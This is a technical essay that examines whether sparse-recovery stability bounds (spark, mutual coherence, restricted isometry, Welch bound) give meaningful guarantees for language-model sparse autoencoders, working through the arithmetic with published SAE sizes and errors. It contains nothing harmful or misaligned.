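# Are sparse-recovery stability bounds vacuous for language-model sparse autoencoders?

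## What does a stability theorem promise, and when is the promise empty?

Sparse recovery, a branch of signal processing and applied mathematics, studies how to write a vector as a combination of a few building blocks from a much larger stock, and when the vector alone determines that combination. Its stability theorems bound the distance between the true combination and one computed from a noisy vector. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are neural networks that interpretability researchers train to split a language model's internal activations into separate features. They also treat each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If the theorems applied to SAEs with useful constants, the features active on a given input would be, up to a known error, the only ones that could account for the activation so sparsely. Whether the constants are useful depends on sizes, sparsity,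 error and a few definitions.

### A few atoms out of many

Let x be a vector of n numbers. A dictionary D is a matrix with n rows and m columns; its columns, the atoms, all have length 1. A code z is a list of m coefficients, one per atom, and it is k-sparse if at most k of them differ from zero. The model is

x = Dz + noise, with z k-sparse.

Without sparsity, the code is ambiguous when m exceeds n. There are then n equations for m unknowns, and adding any non-zero vector that D maps to zero to one solution gives another. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) starts from this problem and the standard remedy, which is to add a criterion and choose the solution that best meets it. The usual criterion is the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Sparse recovery instead chooses the solution with the fewest non-zero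 coefficients.

The running example uses n = 4,096 dimensions, m = 1,000,000 atoms, k = 64 active atoms, and a relative reconstruction error ε of 0.4, where ε is the length of x − Dz divided by the length of x. The square of ε, 0.16, is roughly the fraction of variance unexplained when the activations are centred. Once someone fixes which 64 atoms to use, the system becomes overdetermined, with 4,096 equations in 64 unknowns, and most vectors have no exact solution. Sparsity can therefore remove the ambiguity. Any that remains comes from the number of ways to choose the atoms, about 8 × 10²⁹⁴ (own arithmetic; figures with this label are calculated from a formula and appear in no source).

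An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a non-linearity that sets most entries to zero and leaves the others positive. The result is the code z. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix and adds another bias. The columns of the decoder matrix, rescaled to length 1, are the atoms of D, and x in the model is the activation minus the decoder's bias. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce reconstruction error while keeping z sparse. Unlike in the textbook setting, the dictionary, which has millions of atoms in some trained SAEs, is itself an estimate, and the encoder produces z in a single pass without searching for the sparsest or best-fitting code.

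### Spark, coherence and restricted isometry

The theorems rely mainly on three properties of a dictionary, and three atoms in the plane are enough to illustrate each one. Place unit-length atoms at 0°, 60° and 120°. The middle atom is then the sum of the other two, so a vector equal to it has two codes, one that uses the middle atom alone and one that uses the other two.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients adds up to zero. Every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. Bruckstein and colleagues give a short argument that a spark above 2k is sufficient. If two k-sparse codes produce the same x, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and D sends it to zero. When the spark exceeds 2k, the only such vector is zero, so the codes are equal. For the converse,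 Candes and Tao (2004) point out in *Decoding by Linear Programming* that a dependent set of at most 2k atoms can be split into two groups of at most k. Moving one group to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for the same vector. The three atoms in the plane example have spark 3, so every 1-sparse code is unique but not every 2-sparse code is.

This condition is easy to meet. The running example needs a spark above 128, and a matrix of independent Gaussian entries has the largest possible spark, n + 1 = 4,097, with probability 1. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows meets it. Almost any perturbation, however small, removes an exact linear dependence among a few atoms, so we learn little about a noisy problem from knowing that no such dependence exists.

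Mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It is easy to compute because it depends only on pairs of atoms, and the spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ. For the three atoms 60° apart, μ is 1/2, so this lower bound is 3, which equals the true spark. In high dimensions the bound is usually far below the true spark.

The restricted isometry constant δ_s, which Candes and Tao introduced, measures how nearly D preserves the length of s-sparse codes. It is the smallest δ for which D multiplies the squared length of every such code by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. With the atoms at 0° and 60°, the coefficients 1 and −1 form a code of squared length 2, but the atoms partly cancel and D maps the code to a vector of squared length 1. The coefficients 1 and 1 also form a code of squared length 2, which D maps to a vector of squared length 3. The factors are 1/2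 and 3/2, so δ₂ = 1/2. With all three atoms and coefficients 1, −1 and 1, the resulting vector is zero, so δ₃ = 1.

Recovery depends mainly on the lower side of this condition, which limits how much D can shrink a code. The sparse singular value σ_2k measures this limit. It is the smallest singular value of any submatrix made of 2k atoms, so D never shrinks a 2k-sparse code to less than σ_2k times its length. It is at least √(1 − δ_2k) and at most 1, because D preserves the length of a code with a single nonzero coefficient.

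Moving the atoms shows how the measures part company (own arithmetic, for k = 1):

| Angles of the three atoms | Spark | μ | δ₂ | σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0°, 5°, 90° | 3 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 0°, 0°, 90° | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When two atoms move to within 5° of each other, the spark does not change. It drops only when they coincide. The other measures change as the atoms get closer, and σ₂ falls by a factor of more than ten.

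### From uniqueness to stability

Uniqueness results apply to noise-free data. When a code only has to reproduce x approximately, small changes to its coefficients give other acceptable codes, so Bruckstein and colleagues replace uniqueness with stability. A recovery is stable if the error of the recovered code is at most a constant times the noise. All the later arithmetic depends on the size of this constant, called the stability constant.

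Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) observe in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that the search for sparse representations is in general unstable, and their stability results require both enough sparsity and a favourable dictionary. With the atoms at 0° and 5°, a multiple of either atom approximates a unit vector at 2.5° with an error of about 4.4%, so two codes with no active atom in common fit the vector equally well. In the evenly spread dictionary, the same swap between two neighbouring atoms requires an error of 50% (own arithmetic).

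An error proportional to the noise is also about the best possible. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) considers an oracle that reveals in advance which atoms are active. The coefficients can then be estimated by ordinary least squares, but noise in the span of those atoms still passes into them at roughly full size. A worst-case theorem has to allow for such noise, even though noise in a random direction would do less harm. With 64 active atoms in 4,096 dimensions, only about an eighth of the random noise's length falls in their span (own arithmetic).

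A bound of this kind takes three lines to derive. Suppose that z and z′ are both k-sparse codes on the same dictionary and that both reconstruct x to within relative error ε. Write |v| for the length of a vector v. Then:

1. |D(z − z′)| ≤ |x − Dz| + |x − Dz′| ≤ 2ε|x|, by the triangle inequality.
2. |D(z − z′)| ≥ σ_2k |z − z′|, because z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries.
3. Hence |z − z′| ≤ 2ε|x| / σ_2k.

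The right-hand side of this bound, the two-code inequality, is 2ε/σ_2k when |x| = 1. In the plane, with k = 1, the stability constant 2/σ₂ is 2.8 for the evenly spread atoms and 32 for the pinched ones. For the vector at 2.5°, the inequality limits the distance between the two codes to 1.414, and their actual distance is 1.413 (own arithmetic), so the bound is nearly tight in that case.

The argument is essentially from *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010). The paper proves the bound with σ_2k for the sparsest code that fits the data within a tolerance, which extends stability to the whole range in which sparse codes are unique. A second theorem covers any sufficiently sparse estimate, even "a magic guess", but replaces σ_2k with a smaller singular value, taken over sets of columns as large as the spark allows. When both codes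 are k-sparse, the same proof gives the bound with σ_2k.

The inequality suits SAEs because it applies to codes however they were found. Much of the better-known theory concerns the output of a particular algorithm. Basis pursuit chooses, among the codes that fit, the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, each time taking the atom that reduces the error most. Bruckstein and colleagues state a separate stability theorem for each, and the theorem of Candes and colleagues bounds the error of basis pursuit only. An SAE encoder runs neither procedure, so those theorems do not cover its codes, whatever the dictionary. The two-code inequality uses only two facts about a code, its number of active features and its reconstruction error, and both can be measured on a trained SAE. It limits how much two explanations of one activation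 can disagree, whether or not a true code exists. A reader who believes in a true code may let z′ stand for it, provided that it too is k-sparse and leaves a residual of at most ε. Both codes must use the same dictionary, so the inequality cannot compare codes from two separately trained SAEs.

### Three ways for a guarantee to be empty

The word "vacuous" comes from learning theory, where Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, described many bounds on the error of trained networks as "quantitatively vacuous". For example, a bound on an error rate is vacuous if it exceeds 100%. A sparse-recovery guarantee is vacuous if its hypothesis is false in the case at hand, or if its conclusion is no stronger than what we know without it. A guarantee whose hypothesis nobody can check is a separate case. It may hold, but it gives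 no assurance about a particular dictionary.

A stability theorem's promise is most plainly empty when its hypothesis is false. Coherence theorems require μ to be small relative to 1/k, and isometry theorems require δ at some multiple of k to stay below a threshold. When the requirement isn't met, the theorem implies nothing about recovery, which can still succeed because practice can be far better than the worst case. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.424, so the coherence theorems covered only codes with a single active atom. In noise-free trials on random sparse codes, both basis pursuit and matching pursuit found the right code with up to 26 active atoms.

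It can be hard to check whether a matrix satisfies a stability theorem's hypothesis. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns, is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. Their proof turns a graph into a matrix with one column per edge, whose spark has a certain value exactly when the graph contains a given number of vertices all adjacent to one another. Finding such a group of vertices is a classic hard problem. They then derive the hardness of computing δ_s and of deciding whether a matrix satisfies the isometry condition for a given constant. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) independently proves that deciding the isometry condition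 is hard. Both proofs scale the matrix down until the upper side of the condition holds automatically, which leaves a question about small dependent sets.

These results concern the hardest matrices, and both proofs use values of δ extremely close to 1, so they do not rule out an efficient method for one particular dictionary at a moderate threshold. Brute force is still infeasible, because the running example has about 2.6 × 10⁵⁵² sets of 128 atoms, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ pairs for the coherence (own arithmetic). Certifying that σ_2k is large requires ruling out every bad set of atoms, but one bad set is enough to show that it is small. That set can be a pair, since two atoms with absolute cosine μ force σ_2k down to √(1 − μ) or lower.

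The remaining case is a guarantee whose hypotheses hold but whose conclusion is too weak to matter. An error bound on a code z can be judged against two values. The first is |z|, the error from guessing that z is zero, so a bound of |z| or more does not improve on a guess made without looking at x. The second is √2 |z|, the distance between two non-negative codes of length |z| that share no active feature. This is the largest possible distance between non-negative codes of that length, so a bound at or above it allows complete disagreement about which features are active. A bound of at least |z| but below √2 |z| still carries some information. For example, a bound of |z| forces the cosine between two such codes to be at least 1/2 (own arithmetic).

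The yardsticks are hard to meet in the running example. Set |x| = 1 and, for simplicity, suppose that the residual is orthogonal to the reconstruction and the active atoms are orthogonal to one another. Then |z| = √(1 − 0.16) = 0.917, and the two-code bound is 0.8/σ_2k. Even at the best possible value, σ_2k = 1, the bound is 0.8, or 87% of the length of the code. The bound stays below |z| only if σ_2k is above 0.873, and below √2 |z| only if σ_2k is above 0.617. A single pair of atoms among the million with an absolute cosine of 0.24 violates the first requirement, and a single pair at 0.62 violates the second (own arithmetic). Much of the difficulty comes from the error of 0.4. An error of 0.04 would make the bound ten times smaller for the same dictionary.

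A bound on dictionary error also becomes empty at √2, but for a different reason. When both the atoms and the codes are unknown, the data cannot determine the atoms' order or scale. Garfinkle and Hillar explain that permuting the atoms, or rescaling them and adjusting the coefficients to match, gives an equally good solution. Requiring atoms to have unit length fixes their scale but not their sign. We can therefore flip any atom so that its cosine with another is non-negative, which puts the two at most √2 apart. A theorem that bounds a recovered atom's error by √2 or more thus excludes no direction. A bound slightly below √2 is hardly better, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions lie about 1.405 apart after the best choice of sign (own arithmetic).

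## What sizes, sparsities and errors do real sparse autoencoders have?

The bounds use four numbers from a trained SAE: the activation dimension n, the dictionary size m, the sparsity k and the error ε. Developers nearly always publish m, but the other three can be harder to find. The running example combines values from several SAEs because developers did not state all four for the large ones.

### Published sizes and sparsities

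In 2024 two companies trained SAEs with millions of atoms but did not publish n. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three that Anthropic trained on the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token (the word or word fragment to which an activation belongs), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The paper does not give the model's size, but a LessWrong forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, offers two guesses at n. It would be about 12,000 if the model shared GPT-3's architecture, or about 8,200 if the model was closer in size to Llama-70B, which the post's author thought more likely.

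Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, again without disclosing n (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero, so k is chosen in advance rather than measured as an average. They also fitted a formula for the error in terms of m and k.

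The large open suites generally have smaller dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to 256,000 atoms on most layers and a million on four selected layers of each model. Training targets a chosen average number of active atoms, between 10 and 150. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends 64,000 or 256,000 atoms and an average of 30 to 60 active ones for most uses. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models and lists n, m and k for each.

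We found a complete set of figures only for a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 of this model and reported all the figures needed to calculate the bounds. In the table below, a dash marks a figure missing from the developers' description of the training. We calculated the values of ε ourselves, and used the fitted formula to calculate the unexplained fraction for GPT-4.

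| Model and year of the SAEs | n | m | Active atoms | Training tokens | Unexplained fraction | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | undisclosed | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | mean below 300 | – | at most 35% | at most 0.59 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | undisclosed | 16 million | fixed by TopK | 40 billion | 26% if k = 64 | 0.51 if k = 64 |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | not stated, but weights are public | 16,000 to 1 million | target mean 10 to 150 | – | plotted only | – |
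| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 2026 | 2,048 to 5,120 | 32,768 to 131,072 | 50 or 100 | – | – | – |
| Pythia-160M, 2026 | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 512 million | 16.6% | 0.41 |
| Running example | 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 64 | – | 16% | 0.40 |

The running example uses the n of Qwen3-8B, an m close to those of Anthropic's smallest SAE and Google's widest, and a k between the two Qwen settings. Its error is that of the Pythia SAE, which is optimistic for a larger model. At a million atoms and k = 64, the formula for GPT-4 gives an unexplained fraction of 31%, or an ε of 0.56 (own arithmetic).

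The theorems assume that every code has at most k active atoms, but an average below 300 allows some tokens to have many more. The atom count m also includes dead atoms, which Templeton and colleagues define as those inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of the atoms were dead in their smallest SAE and 65% in their largest. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% at 16 million atoms. A worst-case theorem covers every column of D, including the dead atoms, so deleting them can only improve the constants and would not change any observed code.

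Token counts matter mainly for theorems about how much data is needed to determine the atoms of a learned dictionary. The model card *gemma scope*, for Google's earlier suite on Gemma 2, lists 4 billion training tokens for SAEs with about 16,000 atoms and 16 billion for those with about a million. With k = 64, an average atom in a million-atom SAE would be active on about a million tokens, which is ample for estimating one direction. But 16 billion tokens can include at most 16 billion different sets of active atoms, out of the 8 × 10²⁹⁴ possible in the running example (own arithmetic).

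### From variance unexplained to ε

McDougall and colleagues define the fraction of variance unexplained as the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the dataset mean. If a is an activation, â its reconstruction and ā the mean activation, then

fraction unexplained = mean of |a − â|² / mean of |a − ā|².

When the decoder's bias equals ā, the sparse model's x is a − ā, and the square root of the fraction is a typical value of ε, so 35% gives 0.59 and 16% gives 0.40. Other measures of quality do not convert to ε in this way. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of the 16-million-atom SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, relative to a baseline that sets the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues considered that baseline too easy, and pointed out that the loss after this replacement matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's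 compute.

Centring can change ε a good deal. Suppose the mean accounts for half of the average squared length of the raw activations. An unexplained 16% of the centred variance is then 8% of the raw squared length, so measuring against raw length lowers ε from 0.40 to 0.28 without any change in the SAE (own arithmetic). The guarantee is no better, because the residual and the bound on the difference between two codes stay the same size. They are smaller only relative to the raw activations, which include the mean. The Pythia figure is relative to raw length, because Nelson and colleagues scale each activation to length 1 without first subtracting a mean. Its centred value would be at least as high.

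How activations are scaled also affects the pooled error. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by a single number, as do McDougall and colleagues. This doesn't change any input's ε, but long activations dominate the average. If 1% of activations are ten times as long as the rest and have an ε of 0.1, while the others have an ε of 0.4, the pooled fraction is 8.5%, which converts to an ε of 0.29 (own arithmetic, ignoring the mean), though hardly any input has an ε near that value. Gao and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues instead scale every activation to length 1, which gives each input equal weight.

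The Qwen Team found some activations with very large norms, most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and especially at the first token of a sequence. They filtered these out of the training data because they destabilised the reconstruction objective. McDougall and colleagues exclude special tokens, such as start- and end-of-sequence markers, from their evaluation. An ε measured after such exclusions applies only to the remaining inputs.

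Some theorems assume more than even a well-defined average can provide. Nelson and colleagues prove that two separately trained SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes under several conditions, including that the squared error stays below a threshold on all inputs except a set of probability zero. A mean ε² of 0.16 does not guarantee this. One input in ten could have an ε of 1, no better than a reconstruction of zero, if the other nine had an ε of 0.26. The mean only limits how common large errors are, so that at most a quarter of inputs can have an ε of 0.8 or more (own arithmetic). The two-code inequality is easier to satisfy in this respect because it concerns one activation at a time, so anyone with the SAE can use the error measured on that activation.

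### The error is not independent noise

Recovery theorems treat the residual as noise, and the more favourable ones assume that it points in a random direction. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well linear regression can predict an SAE's error from the activation. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitting the regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and testing them on the rest.

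A linear function of x explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. It would explain none if the error were symmetric noise independent of the signal (own arithmetic), so the size of the error depends systematically on the input. Across SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small SAE's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, was also a good predictor of a larger SAE's error on the same token.

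Predictions of the whole error vector were less accurate, explaining between 15% and 72% of its variance. The lower end of that range doesn't support strong conclusions.

The activation x includes its noise, so a linear map can recover part of that noise from x. If noise made up 16% of the variance in every direction, the best linear map would explain 16% of the noise's variance (own arithmetic). The higher values are harder to account for this way. Engels and colleagues take them as a sign of large linear subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

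They then split the error into the part that a linear map predicts and the remainder, which they call nonlinear. With the number of active atoms fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionary grew. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it poorly and learned features that were less interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the linear part. Both parts raised the language model's loss in proportion to their size.

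The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted has a similar floor. Translated into the letters used here, the unexplained fraction is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on m. At k = 64 the second term is 0.19, so on this fit ε stays above 0.43 however many atoms the dictionary has (own arithmetic). Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could produce such a floor, but this remains a conjecture. The formula holds only while k is small compared with n.

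According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions hurt a model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same size. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the perturbations instead followed the direction between two random activations. An SAE's error therefore resembles a difference between activations more than random noise, at least in its effect on the model. So when we apply the bounds, we cannot assume that the error lies mostly outside the span of the active atoms, as random noise in 4,096 dimensions would.

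### The error of an SAE and the noise of a true dictionary

If activations are sparse combinations of some true set of atoms, plus noise, then the SAE's error is a poor estimate of that noise, because it also includes whatever the SAE failed to learn or encode. The true noise could be much smaller, or even zero.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, postulate that every activation is an exact sparse combination of M atoms, with M unknown and probably very large. An SAE with fewer than M atoms can only approximate such activations, so it has an error even with zero noise. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise distinguishes the dictionary size, which the person training the SAE chooses, from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows.

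An SAE with a full set of atoms would still have some error. In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) consider an SAE that uses the true atoms as both encoder and decoder, on data without noise. Each coefficient is then the inner product of x with an atom, which includes a contribution from every other active atom that is not orthogonal to it. They prove that the loss is at most of the order of the squared interference between atoms, which is small for nearly orthogonal atoms but need not be zero. For 64 random atoms with equal coefficients in 4,096 dimensions, the interference alone produces a relative error of about 12%, even if the encoder selects the right atoms (own arithmetic).

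Nelson and colleagues measured the gap using noiseless synthetic data with known codes. They generated the data from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs of the right size on it. A TopK SAE left 44.7% of the squared length unexplained, partly because the true codes had negative coefficients and TopK in practice produces positive ones. Allowing both signs reduced the figure to 31.8%. Replacing the single-pass encoder with one that refines its code over five steps reduced it to 0.1%, which shows that almost all of the error had come from the SAE.

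The same change had a much smaller effect on Pythia's activations, where the unexplained fraction fell from 17.9% to 14.8%. Engels and colleagues also searched for the code more thoroughly, which reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. So a weak encoder does not explain most of the error on real activations. The rest could come from missing atoms, structure that no sparse linear model captures, training failures or real noise, and we can't determine the proportions from the total error.

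### What an error of 0.4 permits by itself

The running example shows how much ambiguity the error alone causes, even without any defect in the dictionary. Suppose σ_2k equals 1, the best possible case for a stability theorem, so that D preserves the length of every 2k-sparse code. No dictionary with more atoms than dimensions achieves this, because all its atoms would have to be orthogonal.

With |x| = 1 and a residual orthogonal to the reconstruction, as before, each code has length about 0.92, and the two-code inequality allows two codes to differ by up to 0.8. If all 64 active features have the same coefficient, that coefficient is 0.92/8 = 0.115. Replacing s of them with s others changes the code by 0.115 × √(2s), which is at most 0.8 when s ≤ 24. The inequality therefore allows about 24 of the 64 active features to be replaced (own arithmetic).

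Only part of this allowance can be used, because both reconstructions must lie within 0.4 of the same x. Two codes of length 0.92 can therefore differ by at most 0.73, which corresponds to exchanging 20 features. An exchange of 20 is possible with 84 orthogonal atoms, if 44 belong to both codes, 20 belong to each code alone, and x is the unit vector along the sum of the two reconstructions. Each reconstruction is then 0.395 from x. In general, for equal coefficients, the share of active features that can be exchanged is twice the unexplained fraction, which is 32% in the running example and as much as 70% at the 35% ceiling reported for Claude 3 Sonnet (own arithmetic).

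The number of features that can be exchanged depends on the coefficients. The codes in that construction don't have the best-fitting coefficients for their atoms. Neither do those of real SAEs, since the error fell noticeably when Gao and colleagues kept the selected atoms and optimised only the coefficients. If both codes have best-fitting coefficients, only 12 of the 64 features can be exchanged when the coefficients are again equal, but up to 63 can be when they are unequal. For example, one shared atom could carry 68% of the squared length of x, and two separate groups of 63 weak atoms could carry 16% each. A code made of the shared atom and either group would then have an error of exactly 0.4 (own arithmetic). A bound on the distance between codes therefore gives little information about weakly active features.

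If a true code exists with no noise and the SAE has the true dictionary, only the SAE's code has an error, so the difference is at most 0.4 instead of 0.8. Even so, with 64 equal true coefficients, the SAE's code could miss 10 of the true features (own arithmetic).

Only a smaller error can remove these allowances. A better stability constant cannot, because σ_2k is at most 1. To prevent two codes with equal coefficients from differing by even one feature in 64, the unexplained fraction would have to be below 1/128, or about 0.8%, which means an ε below 0.09 (own arithmetic). The floor in the formula for GPT-4 is more than twenty times that fraction.

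## What do coherence bounds guarantee at these sizes?

We calculated the allowances at the end of the last section using the ideal value σ_2k = 1. To apply the two-code inequality to a realistic dictionary, we need a lower bound on σ_2k, which we can get from the mutual coherence μ.

### The 2006 theorems and their sharpening

Donoho and colleagues start from a noiseless signal Dz with a k-sparse code z, and a noisy version x that lies within ε of it. Suppose that we search for the sparsest code that reproduces x to within ε, and call the result ẑ. If

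k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then z is the only code of the noiseless signal that is so sparse, and

|ẑ − z|² ≤ (2ε)² / (1 − μ(2k − 1)).

The search for the sparsest code is combinatorial, so the paper proves a similar theorem for basis pursuit (ℓ1 minimisation), which runs efficiently. This theorem halves the limit on k, to (1 + 1/μ)/4, and replaces 2k − 1 with 4k − 1 in the error bound. A third theorem, for matching pursuit, also requires the noise to be weak compared with the smallest non-zero coefficient. The running example with 64 equal coefficients fails this requirement, because each coefficient is 0.115 and the noise is 0.4.

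If we deliberately overstate the noise level, basis pursuit selects only atoms that belong to the true code. Donoho and colleagues note that the overstatement usually has to be considerable. At an error of 0.4 there is little room for this, because a factor of 2.5 raises the tolerance to the full length of x (own arithmetic). The zero code then fits, and it meets the guarantee trivially because it uses no atoms.

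*On Recovery of Sparse Signals via ℓ1 Minimization* (Cai, Xu and Zhang, 2008) later raised the limit on k for basis pursuit by about 47%. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Signals and an Oracle Inequality* (Cai, Wang and Xu, 2010) then proved that μ < 1/(2k − 1) is enough for stable recovery from noisy data. This is the same condition as k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, so basis pursuit now has the same limit as the exhaustive search.

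They also proved that the condition cannot be relaxed further, as a regular simplex shows. In 2k − 1 dimensions, 2k unit vectors can point to the corners of a simplex, so every pair has a cosine of −1/(2k − 1) and the vectors sum to zero. The sum of any k of them is then minus the sum of the other k, which gives one vector two k-sparse codes with no atom in common. For k = 2, the four vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

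### Why only the largest cosine counts

The error bound for the sparsest code comes from replacing σ_2k in the two-code inequality with an estimate. The estimate uses the Gram matrix of any 2k atoms, which is the square table of their inner products. The atoms have unit length, so the diagonal entries are 1 and the other entries are cosines between different atoms. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is the square of the smallest singular value of the 2k atoms.

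Gershgorin's theorem locates the eigenvalues of a matrix without computing them. Each one lies in a disc centred on a diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Here every centre is 1, and each row has 2k − 1 other entries of size at most μ. No eigenvalue can therefore be smaller than 1 − (2k − 1)μ, and since this holds for every choice of 2k atoms,

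σ_2k² ≥ 1 − (2k − 1)μ.

Substituting this into 2ε/σ_2k and squaring gives the theorem's bound. The limit on k is where the right-hand side reaches zero and no longer rules out a linear dependence.

The estimate ignores nearly everything about the dictionary. In the running example, a set of 128 atoms has 8,128 cosines. The estimate replaces each of them with the largest of the 5 × 10¹¹ cosines in the whole dictionary and assumes that their signs combine in the most harmful way. A simplex attains this worst case, but few other sets of atoms do. In numerical trials, Donoho and colleagues found that typical behaviour was far better than their bounds guarantee.

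### The smallest coherence a million atoms can have

A dictionary cannot hold many atoms in few dimensions and keep all of them nearly orthogonal. The Welch bound states how large μ must be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the main steps of the derivation, which uses the Gram matrix of all m atoms:

1. The diagonal consists of m ones, so the eigenvalues add up to m.
2. At most n eigenvalues differ from zero, because the atoms lie in n dimensions. Their squares have the smallest sum when all n are equal to m/n, so that sum is at least m²/n.
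3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all entries. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − n)/n for the squared cosines.
4. These come from m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared cosine is at least as large as the average one.

Hence

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

For n = 4,096 dimensions and m = 1,000,000 atoms, the lower bound on the coherence μ is 0.0156, or about 1/64. When m is much larger than n, this bound is close to 1/√n, so a coherence theorem can cover k only up to about √n/2. Covering k = 64 requires μ below 1/127, which is possible for at most 5,489 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. A million atoms would need about 15,900 dimensions (own arithmetic).

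The same calculation rules out a coherence guarantee for two of the trained SAEs described earlier. No dictionary with Qwen-Scope's dimensions and atom counts can have a coherence low enough to cover k above 39, and those SAEs use 50 or 100 active atoms. For the Pythia-160M SAE, the ceiling is 15 and the SAE uses 40 (own arithmetic). These ceilings hold for every matrix of the same shape, so calculating them doesn't require measuring the decoder.

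A dictionary can reach the Welch bound only if all pairs of atoms have the same absolute cosine, which is impossible once m exceeds n(n + 1)/2. Each atom a defines a symmetric matrix aaᵀ, and the inner product of two such matrices is the squared cosine between their atoms. If all these squared cosines equal the same number below 1, the matrices are linearly independent, so there can be at most n(n + 1)/2 of them, the dimension of the space of symmetric n × n matrices. For n = 4,096 the limit is 8,390,656 atoms. The running example is well below this, but a dictionary of 16 million atoms in 4,096 dimensions would be above it, so its coherence would have to be higher than the Welch bound.

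A coherence of 1/64 is also achievable at the size of the running example. Kerdock codes, a classical family of error-correcting codes, give more than eight million unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and no pair has an absolute cosine similarity above 1/64.

### Three dictionaries of a million atoms

For the best conceivable dictionary, with μ = 1/64, the theorem for the sparsest code applies up to k = 32 and the 2006 theorem for ℓ1 applies up to k = 16. The running example has k = 64, so neither theorem applies to it.

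A dictionary of random directions does much worse, because among 5 × 10¹¹ pairs a few are bound to be fairly close. The usual estimate of the largest cosine, √(2 ln N / n) for N pairs, gives 0.115, which allows k up to 4. This estimate is slightly too high. The exact distribution of the cosines gives a median of 0.110 for the largest one. Since k = 5 requires μ below 1/9, the guarantee also covers k = 5 for about three in five random dictionaries (own arithmetic).

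If any two atoms in a learned dictionary have an absolute cosine of 1/3 or more, the theorem covers codes with at most one active atom (k = 1), however well separated the other atoms are. If the absolute cosine is 0.9, the 2006 theorem for ℓ1 doesn't cover even those with one active atom.

The error bound for the sparsest code can fail the two yardsticks from the first section even when its hypothesis holds. The table therefore also gives the largest k at which the bound passes them, for ε = 0.4 and |z| = 0.917 (own arithmetic).

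| Dictionary | μ | Largest k, ℓ1 theorem of 2006 | Largest k, sparsest code | Largest k with bound below √2 \|z\| | Largest k with bound below \|z\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 0.0156 | 16 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Random | about 0.11 | 2 | 4 or 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learned, with one pair at 0.9 | 0.9 | none | 1 | none | none |

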